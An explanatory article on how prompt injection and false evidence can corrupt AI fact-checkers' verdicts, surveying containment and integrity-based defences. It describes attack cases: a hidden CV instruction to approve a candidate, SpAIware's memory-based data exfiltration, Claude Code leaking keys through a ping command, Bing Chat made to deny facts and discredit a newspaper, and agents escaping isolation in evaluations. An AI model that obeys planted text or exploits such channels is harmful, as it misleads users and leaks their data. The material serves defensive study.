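# Verdict integrity when prompt injection targets AI fact-checkers

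## How an AI fact-checker reaches a verdict and how planted text gets in

An AI fact-checker is a system built on a language model that gathers evidence about a claim and returns a verdict with a justification. The verdict is a label such as "supported" or "refuted", and the justification is the reasons and citations published with it. Newsrooms lack the staff to check everything by hand, and researchers proposed automation to help fact-checkers, moderators and citizen journalists, as Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos recount in *AVeriTeC* (2023). The public now uses such systems directly. On X, anyone can ask the bots @Grok or @AskPerplexity to check a claim and get a verdict with its justification, as He, Li and colleagues note in *Fact2Fiction* (2025).

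AI fact-checkers read pages and posts written by strangers, some of whom care what the verdict is. A fact-checker has verdict integrity when nobody with a stake in the verdict can change it or its justification by planting text.

### From a claim to a justification

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) combines earlier work into a four-stage framework of claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Later systems keep these stages, and many add a step that splits the claim into questions. Searching and reading should be considered separately because planted text has to get through both.

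When the fact-checker is a chatbot, the user chooses the claim. In a system that scans news or posts, a program looks for statements that are specific enough to check and could do harm if false, the two criteria that Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues give in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). The program may also compare a new claim with earlier fact-checks to avoid checking it again, a step described as "claim matching" in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024). Claims often need rewording before anyone can search for them. One claim in AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, originally read "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women". It could not be checked until an annotator replaced "we" with Nigeria, where the speaker was a presidential candidate.

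Next the system splits the claim into questions. InFact, which won the first AVeriTeC competition, writes its questions at the start, answers each from evidence and combines the answers. DEFAME, which is about as accurate, instead plans each search based on what earlier searches found. An example from He and colleagues shows how splitting helps. The claim is that Sean Connery refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. Searching for the whole claim finds pages that repeat the story, but asking what kind of source first published the letter leads to Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple, which is enough to refute the claim.

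The AI fact-checker then turns each question into one or more search queries and runs them on the open web or on a store of pages collected in advance. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a paper on what human fact-checkers need from these tools, warns that standard search engines rank pages by relevance, which is a poor guide to how useful a page is for judging whether a claim is true. A page on the right topic can rank well no matter who wrote it.

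*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the reading step, measuring each part of a fact-checker on 293 claims. In one version, the language model works as an agent with tools. At each step it can search, read passages it has found, re-rank them or finish, with at most six searches and twelve steps per claim. The agent can pass on only passages it has read, in a packet of no more than eight passages and 16,000 characters. A final call to the language model, the "judge", receives only the claim and that packet. Because space in the packet is limited, the versions that search in rounds can replace a passage they had already selected with a newly found one. A planted passage could therefore do harm by displacing good evidence as well as by what it contains.

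The judge returns a verdict, a written justification, the passages it cites, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a stance and confidence for each passage. Ordinary code then accepts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the judge gave at least one passage the same stance with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This rule only checks that the judge's reply is consistent with itself, so a fabricated passage can satisfy it if the judge takes the passage to refute the claim.

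AI fact-checkers also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system using one small open model. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that contradicts this, and the judge's written reasoning ended with "refuted", but its verdict field read "supported". The code found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". On AVeriTeC claims, the simplest version of the system was right 65.0% of the time, even with small stores built from the annotators' own evidence. Larger models may do better, but any estimate of the damage from planted text still has to account for a baseline error rate well above zero.

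The justification comes last in the framework, though in this system the judge writes it together with the verdict. It explains how the evidence leads to the label, and it may go beyond what the sources state. For example, if a claim says 50% of a group was vaccinated by 1 February and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January, the AVeriTeC guidelines let the writer reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Most readers see only the justification, not the rest of the work behind the label. If planted text has changed the verdict, they may still get a fluent argument with citations.

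### The labels

FEVER, a widely used benchmark of claims derived from Wikipedia, has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC has four. Its annotation guidelines define a claim as supported if the arguments and evidence presented bear it out, and refuted if they contradict it. "Not enough evidence" applies when the evidence leaves some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted, or when it shows that suitable evidence cannot be found. "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers claims on which the sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading. The guidelines' example of a true but misleading claim is "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

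The choice between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" depends on how much evidence one would expect to find. Annotators may mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, because much has been written about Shakira and none of it connects her to Canada. They should mark the claim that a 2020 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide one since independence as "not enough evidence", because an earlier curfew might have left no trace online. A fact-checker therefore relies on the absence of evidence as well as on the evidence it finds, so a single added page can change its verdict.

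### Planted instructions and false evidence

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal distinction between commands and data. Databases had a similar weakness, which their designers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a complete fix.

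The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term "indirect prompt injection" when the planted text comes from a third party who controls a document or web page. The attacker does not need to interact with the system directly, and the victim is often the system's user. The text can sit in parts of a page that a human visitor does not see. A fact-checker can encounter planted text in the post it is checking or in any page a search returns. The stores of pages that come with AVeriTeC draw on 397,491 sources, according to a count by He and colleagues, and these include sites where any user can publish. Text from a page can also influence the next search, and one version of the system that Pavlíček and colleagues built checks each follow-up query for embedded instructions before running it.

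A party that wants a particular verdict can also lie. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) separates planted commands from planted information with two versions of an advertisement for a £100 airline ticket, written for an AI agent that is shopping for its user. One version tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. This is a planted instruction, meaning a command to the model placed in a page. The other version promises a 90% refund after three days, which is a very good offer if the seller keeps the promise. If the seller is lying, the advertisement is false evidence, meaning planted text that asserts something untrue or misleading without giving a command. The wording is the same whether or not the seller is lying, so the agent can distinguish the two cases only from facts about the seller.

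NIST lists poisoning a system's document store as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although the planted text can consist entirely of false statements. Schlichtkrull treats the two as separate. The distinction matters here because a defence that removes commands would leave the refund offer in place.

A fact-checker cannot protect itself by refusing to read anything from a party with a stake in the answer, because it sometimes needs that party's own publications to check ordinary claims. The AVeriTeC guidelines discuss a false report that the Reserve Bank of India had banned ₹2,000 notes and introduced ₹1,000 ones. No page denied the report. The annotator first established that the bank posts all official announcements on its website, then searched the site and found no such announcement. The bank had an interest in the matter, but its website was the only place where a missing announcement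 was evidence against the report. A company's accounts and a ministry's statistics also come from interested parties, and a fact-checker needs those too.

Schlichtkrull argues more generally that a system that gathers information has to be open to persuasion, and that the hard part is knowing which persuasion to reject. He proposes a source criticism step, in which the system looks for outside evidence about who wrote a page and how reliable they are before weighing its content. Some test designers already assume that the supply of evidence is hostile. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition on claims that combine pictures and text, in which the organisers deliberately put adversarial and irrelevant material into the evidence store to imitate the results of an open web search.

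### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms to information by three properties. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes its definitions of them from US law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information, and unauthorised disclosure breaches it. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that people can get and use information. The standard, as reproduced by the archives project InterPARES Trust, defines a loss of availability as the disruption of access to or use of information or a system.

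Exfiltration, the transfer of private data from a system to an attacker, is a loss of confidentiality. An unauthorised action, such as a payment the user never asked for, is usually a loss of integrity, though it can also expose data or shut a service down. An attack on availability could be as simple as planting an instruction for a chatbot not to use its search tool.

Under NIST's 2025 scheme, a corrupted verdict is an integrity violation, a category that covers attacks that make an AI system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Examples in the scheme include wrong summaries, suppressed sources, and agents hijacked to carry out an attacker's task. A corrupted verdict fits the 2004 wording less closely, because someone who plants text on their own web page modifies only that page and does not change any record the fact-checker holds.

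### Five pages about lead in tap water

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an AI fact-checker about the claim that tap water in a city's old town contains more lead than the law allows. The checker has two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening a page. It holds no private data and cannot send messages, spend money or alter files. Its only output is a verdict with a justification.

The checker splits the claim into questions about the legal limit, the measurements at old-town taps and the age of the pipes. It searches and opens five pages: a notice from the city's health department, a newspaper article, a university laboratory's measurements, a thread on a residents' forum and a page on the water company's website. Suppose the claim is true and a careful reader of all five would label it "supported". The water company wants the verdict to be "refuted". Its page has the most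 complete map of the city's pipes, so it is worth opening.

The company could plant an instruction, in letters the same colour as the background, telling any AI system that reads the page to label the claim refuted. Or it could plant false evidence, a plainly visible sentence reporting that an independent laboratory retested the old town's taps last month and found every sample within the limit, when no such retest took place. If either text works, the user reads "refuted", with a justification that may cite the company's page. No private data leaks, because the checker holds none. Both tools do only what they were designed to do, and the service stays up.

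The company might settle for a verdict of "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", since either would also prevent the user from seeing "supported". The attacker defined by He and colleagues has the stricter goal of turning a verdict into its opposite, so a success rate based on their definition leaves out these smaller shifts.

Researchers and security agencies take four approaches to cases like this. Some expect models to keep obeying some planted text, so they argue that designers should limit the data, tools and channels available to a model once it has read untrusted material. A second group treats the verdict as the target of attack and requires it to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant text to what the system reads. A third trains the model to resist instructions that arrive inside pages. A fourth argues that false evidence matters more than hidden instructions, because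 it can change a verdict without instructing the model to do anything.

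## The case for limiting what a compromised model can do

Containment means limiting the data, tools and channels a model can use once it has read untrusted text. If its advocates are right that models will keep obeying some planted text, a designer cannot secure a system just by making its model harder to fool, and also has to limit the damage a fooled model can do.

Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other groups make the strongest version of this argument in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They want engineers to treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. The operating system checks each request for a file or network connection against a policy before granting it. In an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as email or a command line, the model could propose any action, and separate, ordinary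 software called the reference monitor would decide whether to allow it. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action in time, no security violation has occurred, even if an attacker had complete control of the model.

The premise rests mainly on a long record of failed defences. Image classifiers can be manipulated in a similar way, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the problem remains unsolved after more than ten years of research. For language models, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers always seem to get through without much extra effort. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a defence that relies on the model to separate instructions from data.

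Nobody has proved this, and better training may greatly lower the success rate. The case for containment holds either way, because a designer still cannot list in advance the inputs that will work. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects on similar grounds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He calls 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction and needs only one version to succeed.

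### Why data theft came first

Researchers have shown many times that planted text can make real products leak data. In a June 2025 post, Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before the post.

One of the better-known attacks, SpAIware, worked against ChatGPT's Mac app. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it, the attack began when the app read an untrusted document or web page containing a planted instruction. The app saved the instruction to its "Memories" feature, which keeps information about the user between conversations. From then on, the app sent everything the user discussed to the attacker's server by requesting an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text.

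Another attack targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Following an instruction hidden in a code file, the agent read secret keys from a settings file and then ran "ping", a command that normally tests a network connection. It included the keys in the address it pinged, and the address lookup sent them to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping without asking.

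Vendors quickly fixed nearly all the cases on Willison's list, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. This is containment, because the model might still follow the planted instruction but could no longer send any data out.

Theft and unauthorised actions also got attention first because they are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, notes that companies cannot always undo a disclosure, and that payments and changes to live systems may also be hard to reverse. Another reason is probably that software can check for these harms more easily. It can check whether an email is going to an outside address without understanding the email, but to check whether a summary is fair, it would have to read and judge the sources itself.

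### Breaking the chain

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, access to private data lets the model read something worth stealing, and external communication lets it send that data to the attacker. Removing any one capability therefore prevents the theft, even if the model would follow injected instructions.

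The communication channel is harder to remove than it looks. Willison warns that a tool that can make any web request can pass on stolen data, and that loading an image or showing the user a link to click may be enough. People can also assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. GitHub's official connector for AI models combined all three elements in a single tool. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read.

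The trifecta describes theft, but an agent that leaks nothing can still delete files or send messages on an attacker's orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
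- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designer can remove untrusted input [A] by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or access to private data [B] by running it in a test environment without real data. To remove the ability to act or communicate externally without supervision [C], the designer can let it send messages only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent's configuration may also change partway through a task. For instance, the agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

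The rule reduces the worst outcomes, but an agent that follows it can still obey instructions that don't come from its user. Meta allows a web research assistant to combine [A] and [C] if its browser runs in isolation and holds none of the user's logged-in sessions. Such an assistant can fill in forms on arbitrary websites, so a planted instruction could presumably make it submit one. The fact-checker in the tap-water example easily satisfies the rule because it holds no private data.

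### Six ways to build a restricted agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make containment a design principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. A filter that only makes such an action unlikely does not meet this standard. Under a similar principle in OpenAI's guide, retrieved content may influence what an agent does but must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself.

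Limiting what a compromised model can do also limits the range of tasks an agent can perform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans two steps, reading today's calendar and emailing the boss's address, and the system carries out only those steps. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an order to forward the user's inbox elsewhere, the assistant cannot follow it, because the plan has no such step. But the email's text comes from the calendar, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection there could alter the email's body arbitrarily.

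A fixed plan also gives less protection when its steps are powerful. An assistant whose plan only allows it to find and move files might still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance because the right next step depends on the result of the last one.

The map-reduce pattern isolates documents from one another. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email the information in them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, an instruction in any file can take over the job. In the map step, the system instead gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no harmful tools and may answer only whether the file is an invoice. The reduce step collects the matching files and sends the email.

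The designer can run the reduce step without a language model, using an operation that tolerates tampering with individual inputs. A second model can also do it if ordinary code first checks that each result is in a form that can't contain an instruction, such as a number. The attacker can still get a file wrongly counted as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting an actual invoice.

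Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose the user wants to email someone whose address appears on a web page. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address, and ordinary software stores the result in a variable. The privileged model can then direct the software to send a message to the address in that variable, but it receives only the variable's name, so instructions on the web page never reach it.

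The quarantined model can still be wrong, or an attacker can make it wrong. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. An agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person, even if the invoice contains no command.

The other three patterns are simpler or extend these:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot might only be able to send a link to the last order or point to the settings page.
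- In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models. It is a more flexible form of planning in advance, and it leaves the body of the email to the boss just as exposed.
- Context minimisation removes text the model no longer needs. If a customer asks for a car quote and slips in an order to give a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

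### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control deals with the bank account problem by tracking where each piece of data came from. The system labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks any flow that breaks a policy on those labels. Dorothy Denning published the method's standard mathematical form in 1976. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) expresses the two labels as questions about who may observe the data and which sources influenced it.

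Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the simplest version. For secrecy, data is either public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H, for high). For integrity, it is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Each pair forms a small lattice, which is a set with an order and a rule for combining its members. The order shows which way data may move:

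L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U

Public data may go where secret data is allowed, and trusted data may go where untrusted data is allowed, but neither may move the other way. When the system mixes data, the result takes the more restrictive label, which mathematicians call the join (⊔):

L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U

Every item carries one label for trust and one for secrecy. A user's request normally has the label (T, L), a public web page (U, L) and a record from a company's own database (T, H). A summary of the web page and the company record has the label (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H). It is secret because part of it came from the company record, and untrusted because part of it came from the web page, no matter how much trusted material is added.

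The same approach works with named people. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Tracking trust means combining the sets of people who could have written to each document, because any of them could have influenced the result.

Tracking is harder with a language model because nobody can say exactly which parts of its input shaped its output. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. One of their policies permits a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows data to be sent to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

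Suppose a user asks a model to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project, and one email contains an order to send the user's top message to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, everything it produces is untrusted. The first policy therefore blocks both the message to the attacker and the summary the user wanted. Costa and colleagues built FIDES to recover some of the lost usefulness by hiding untrusted results in variables, as the dual LLM pattern does.

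FIDES also lets a quarantined model give restricted forms of answers to questions about a hidden text. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to convey a new instruction, so a policy may let it influence a consequential action, but in a fact-check that bit could be the verdict.

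The main test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant text in tool results. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the checks switched off, some attacks succeeded against FIDES and every other design Costa and colleagues tested. The protection therefore came from the checks and did not depend on the model detecting the planted text.

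Limiting what a compromised model can do makes a system considerably less useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this type complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, writes a complete plan before any tool runs and then checks the labels throughout it. When nobody was attacking, the label checks reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because they rejected plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks, so the checks only reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attempts (0.4%) to zero. That is a poor trade on these numbers, though the test used a stock attack that nobody had adapted to SPA.

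Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons miss a benefit. Agents in real use often ask for human approval before any risky action, and labels can show when asking is unnecessary. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

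The guarantees cover only the information flows that the system tracks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that combines labels with the dual LLM pattern. A program might first record that a customer is rich, then change the record only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL attaches no secrecy label, and the record still counts as public even though it reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose guarantees have machine-checked proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

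The barrier around the model must also be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that the model may attack the monitor itself. It cites internal evaluations at OpenAI, run with some of the models' safeguards reduced, in which agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Text that an attacker has altered

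Advocates of containment know that planted text can also change what a model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list "manipulation of the agent's reasoning or output" among attackers' aims, along with data theft, unauthorised use of tools and denial of service. One of their ten case studies is a product recommender that reads customer reviews and summarises each product's good and bad points. It has no sensitive data or consequential tools to protect, but a planted instruction in a review could make it recommend a rival product.

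Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose map-reduce, in which a separate copy of the model reads each review and reports only on fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the system adds up the reports. A malicious review can still claim that its own product has every good quality, but it cannot affect how the system reads the other reviews. They accept this because the attacker could do as much by writing a good review. They aim to stop an injection from achieving more than ordinary content could, and do not try to catch reviews that lie. The approach works best when there are many reviews and each has little effect on the total.

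Costa and colleagues treat responses to the user as "inconsequential", so their system checks policies just before tool calls. They add that a designer can also check responses where that assumption does not fit. SPA checks responses and treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, however well the model writes it. If an item is less trusted than the policy for the user's screen requires, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker.

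Other advocates exclude altered answers from their scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* focuses on policies governing an agent's actions and does not try to eliminate a model's errors or deception. Meta states that following the Rule of Two is not enough to prevent "lower consequence outcomes of prompt injection", and gives misinformation in the agent's response as an example. That ranking makes sense for an email assistant, where a misleading summary usually does less harm than a stranger reading the inbox.

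## The case that the verdict itself is the target

People use a fact-checker for its verdict and the reasons behind it, and it has little else to get right, so planted text that changes the verdict defeats the system's purpose. An email assistant that writes a misleading summary, by contrast, may still have kept the user's messages private and taken no action on a stranger's orders.

The argument for treating the verdict as the asset to protect is that a defence that watches for leaked secrets and forbidden tool calls would not detect an attack on it. In the tap-water example, the water company can get the "refuted" verdict it wants without any private data, and the checker only has to search, read and answer as usual.

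Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list two assets that such defences protect: the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. This threat model, which they describe as standard in the literature, does not cover a verdict shown to a user. They write that policing actions does nothing about a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary, and they expect this gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on action checks, so they had no commercial reason to stress the gap.

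Narisetty and colleagues found that a small open model with no defence never carried out a planted task on AgentDojo's office tasks. In one run, the user asked how many appointments there were on 15 May. A calendar entry contained an order to email a security code to an outsider, and the model ignored it and listed the three appointments. They conclude that small agents tend to resist injection when they only have to read and report. This may not extend to fact-checkers, because the test didn't include an order to give a particular verdict. Emailing a security code is quite different from what the user requested, but answering "refuted" is the kind of output a fact-checker is already about to produce.

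In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that do fit the task, using phone agents that choose among products, hotels or restaurants, often under a condition such as "cheapest". They altered the screen at the moment of choice, for instance by adding text to one item's title or picture. They counted an attack as successful if the agent picked the attacker's item and had not picked it in a matching run on the clean screen. In commercial apps, 45.8% of attacks succeeded. The share of runs in which the agent completed a selection also rose, from 42.0% to 72.4%, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

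The percentages don't carry over to verdicts, because they come from shopping and booking choices and much of the planted text consisted of open commands. The attacked agents also explored and checked less before choosing. An attack on a fact-checker might likewise shorten its search, which could show in the search history but wouldn't violate any permission.

### How researchers classified manipulated answers

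Concern about altered answers goes back to the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, sorted the threats into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. In most of their earlier examples, the attacker gives the model a malicious side task, such as coaxing a journalist into revealing their real name. With manipulated content, the attacker instead corrupts the task the user asked for.

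The researchers demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. They hid instructions in the code of a web page stored on their own computer, and the chatbot read the page through a browser sidebar. One instruction made it summarise search results wrongly. They called this an "untargeted integrity attack", because the attacker did not choose the wrong answer. Another instruction told the chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The water company's aim is closer to the Einstein case, because the company wants one particular label.

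Another instruction told Bing Chat to give no answers from *The New York Times*. When the testers asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that it was known for misinformation and searched for evidence to support this. In one session, it cited an article reporting that Twitter had removed the newspaper's "verified" tick as evidence that the paper had lost credibility. The planted text thus produced both a false judgment and a justification that cited a real article, so checking only that the article existed would not have revealed the problem.

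Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks but did not report success rates, though they noted that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. Their results show that planted text could alter answers in a 2023 product, but not how often it does so in current ones. They also anticipated that a second model supervising the first without reading its sources might catch a scam but could miss disinformation, because nobody can tell whether a summary is accurate without the sources. If the supervisor reads them too, the planted text can also reach it.

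Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) build on this work in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. For systems that generate text or images, the attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse (getting round the owner's limits on the output). Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three. The same hidden-text technique could steal a document from one system and change a verdict in another. Vassilev and colleagues warn that in integrity attacks the change in behaviour is often too subtle for the user to notice.

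The classification of attacks on older, predictive AI systems gives more support to the idea that a wrong label can be a violation in itself. Integrity violations in those systems include evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known case, researchers altered stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs. The system's job was to output the right label, and the attack made it output a wrong one without stealing anything from it or making it run a forbidden command. A fact-checker's verdict is also a label, so specialists in attacks on machine learning would be using a familiar category if they called a manipulated verdict an integrity violation.

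### Four integrity properties

Knowing the category of harm isn't enough for a designer to recognise a breach, and Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to provide a test in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is correct if the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for a realistic C compiler. An agent similarly turns a user's request into plans, tool calls and operations on a computer. Qu and colleagues want a comparable standard that requires the agent's actions to faithfully reflect the user's intent.

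They trace attacks to two sources, the untrusted data an agent reads and the untrusted tools it runs, and derive four properties that a secure agent must have together:

- Tool integrity means that every add-on or script does only what it declares. An image-generation add-on that secretly reads the user's login key breaks it.
- Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent that is supposed to summarise an email, but forwards the user's files because the email told it to, breaks it.
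- Data-flow integrity means that data moves between tools only where its origin permits. An agent breaks it by sending a colleague a bug report that contains secret settings from the user's computer.
- Judgment integrity means that the agent's decisions follow from the user's objectives and that untrusted data does not distort them. An agent that reviews scientific papers breaks it by praising a paper too highly because the paper says leading experts regard it as the best work in the field.

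Qu and colleagues argue that four kinds of integrity are sufficient because an agent is always reasoning about data, constructing an action or executing one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. Instruction integrity and data-flow integrity protect the construction of actions, and tool integrity protects their execution.

In the tap-water example, judgment integrity has to provide nearly all the protection, because the checker's two tools are trustworthy and it has no private data to leak. The company's hidden order to label the claim "refuted" is a matter of judgment integrity in Qu and colleagues' scheme, because it corrupts the reasoning that leads to the verdict. The order may look like a breach of instruction integrity, but they use that category to stop tool calls the user did not intend, and this order changes no tool call.

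### The formula and the tap water

Qu and colleagues express judgment integrity as an equation that must hold for every task-irrelevant δ:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tap-water example |
|---|---|---|
| q | the user's query | whether old-town tap water contains more lead than the law allows |
| d | the untrusted data the agent must read | the five pages |
| δ | the content an attacker injects | the text the water company adds to its page |
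| d ⊕ δ | the data with the injected content in it | the five pages, including the company's addition |
| J | the agent's decision, given a query and data | the verdict |

Qu and colleagues call an addition task-irrelevant when it leaves "the ground-truth answer that a correct reasoner would produce" unchanged. The company's hidden order qualifies because invisible letters on a page about pipes don't change the amount of lead in the water, and no competent reader would count them as evidence about it. If the checker returns "supported" for the clean pages, it must therefore do the same for the pages containing the order. A change to "not enough evidence" would also be a breach, although He and colleagues count only complete reversals in their success rate.

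The equation resembles noninterference, a long-established property in computer security. According to *AgentSecBench* (2026), noninterference concerns whether changing a protected input can affect an observed output. A fact-checker can't meet that standard for web pages in general, because the pages are supposed to affect the verdict. Qu and colleagues therefore forbid only the influence of additions that should make no difference, so the property is only as clear as the distinction between relevant and irrelevant text.

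Judgment integrity does not guarantee accuracy, because the equation compares one verdict with another, not with the facts. A checker would satisfy it by answering "refuted" to every claim, or by misreading the clean pages and repeating the mistake on the altered ones. Anyone who uses the equation as a test also has to measure how often the verdicts on clean pages are correct.

Applying the equation to a real fact-checker requires further choices. Language model output is usually somewhat random, so a checker may return different verdicts for the same five pages even without an attacker. Hu and colleagues handled this in their phone tests by running each task ten times and using the same random seeds for the clean and altered versions. The data d must also include every page the checker might find. If it covers only the pages the checker finally reads, the equation doesn't account for an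 attacker who pushes good evidence out of the search results.

Qu and colleagues define J as a decision, such as a score, a ranking or an accept-or-reject choice, which makes the justification harder to include. A planted sentence could leave the label at "supported" but distort the reasons, for example by making the checker describe the excess lead as trivial. Adding the justification to J would cover this, but two honest explanations of the same verdict rarely match word for word, so a tester would have to decide which differences count.

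### How existing defences score

Qu and colleagues grade eleven defences on the four properties. A defence gets full marks if it provably enforces a property and partial marks if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could get round. They give no defence full marks for judgment integrity, while five get partial marks and six get none.

The six include defences built on rules for tool calls. CaMeL, which combines data labels with the dual LLM pattern, gets full marks for instruction and data-flow integrity but none for judgment. An attacker can distort the model's assessment of a document without causing any unauthorised tool call, so CaMeL's checks have nothing to block. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that grant an agent only the access it needs, and DRIFT, which looks for departures from a plan made in advance, also get no marks for judgment.

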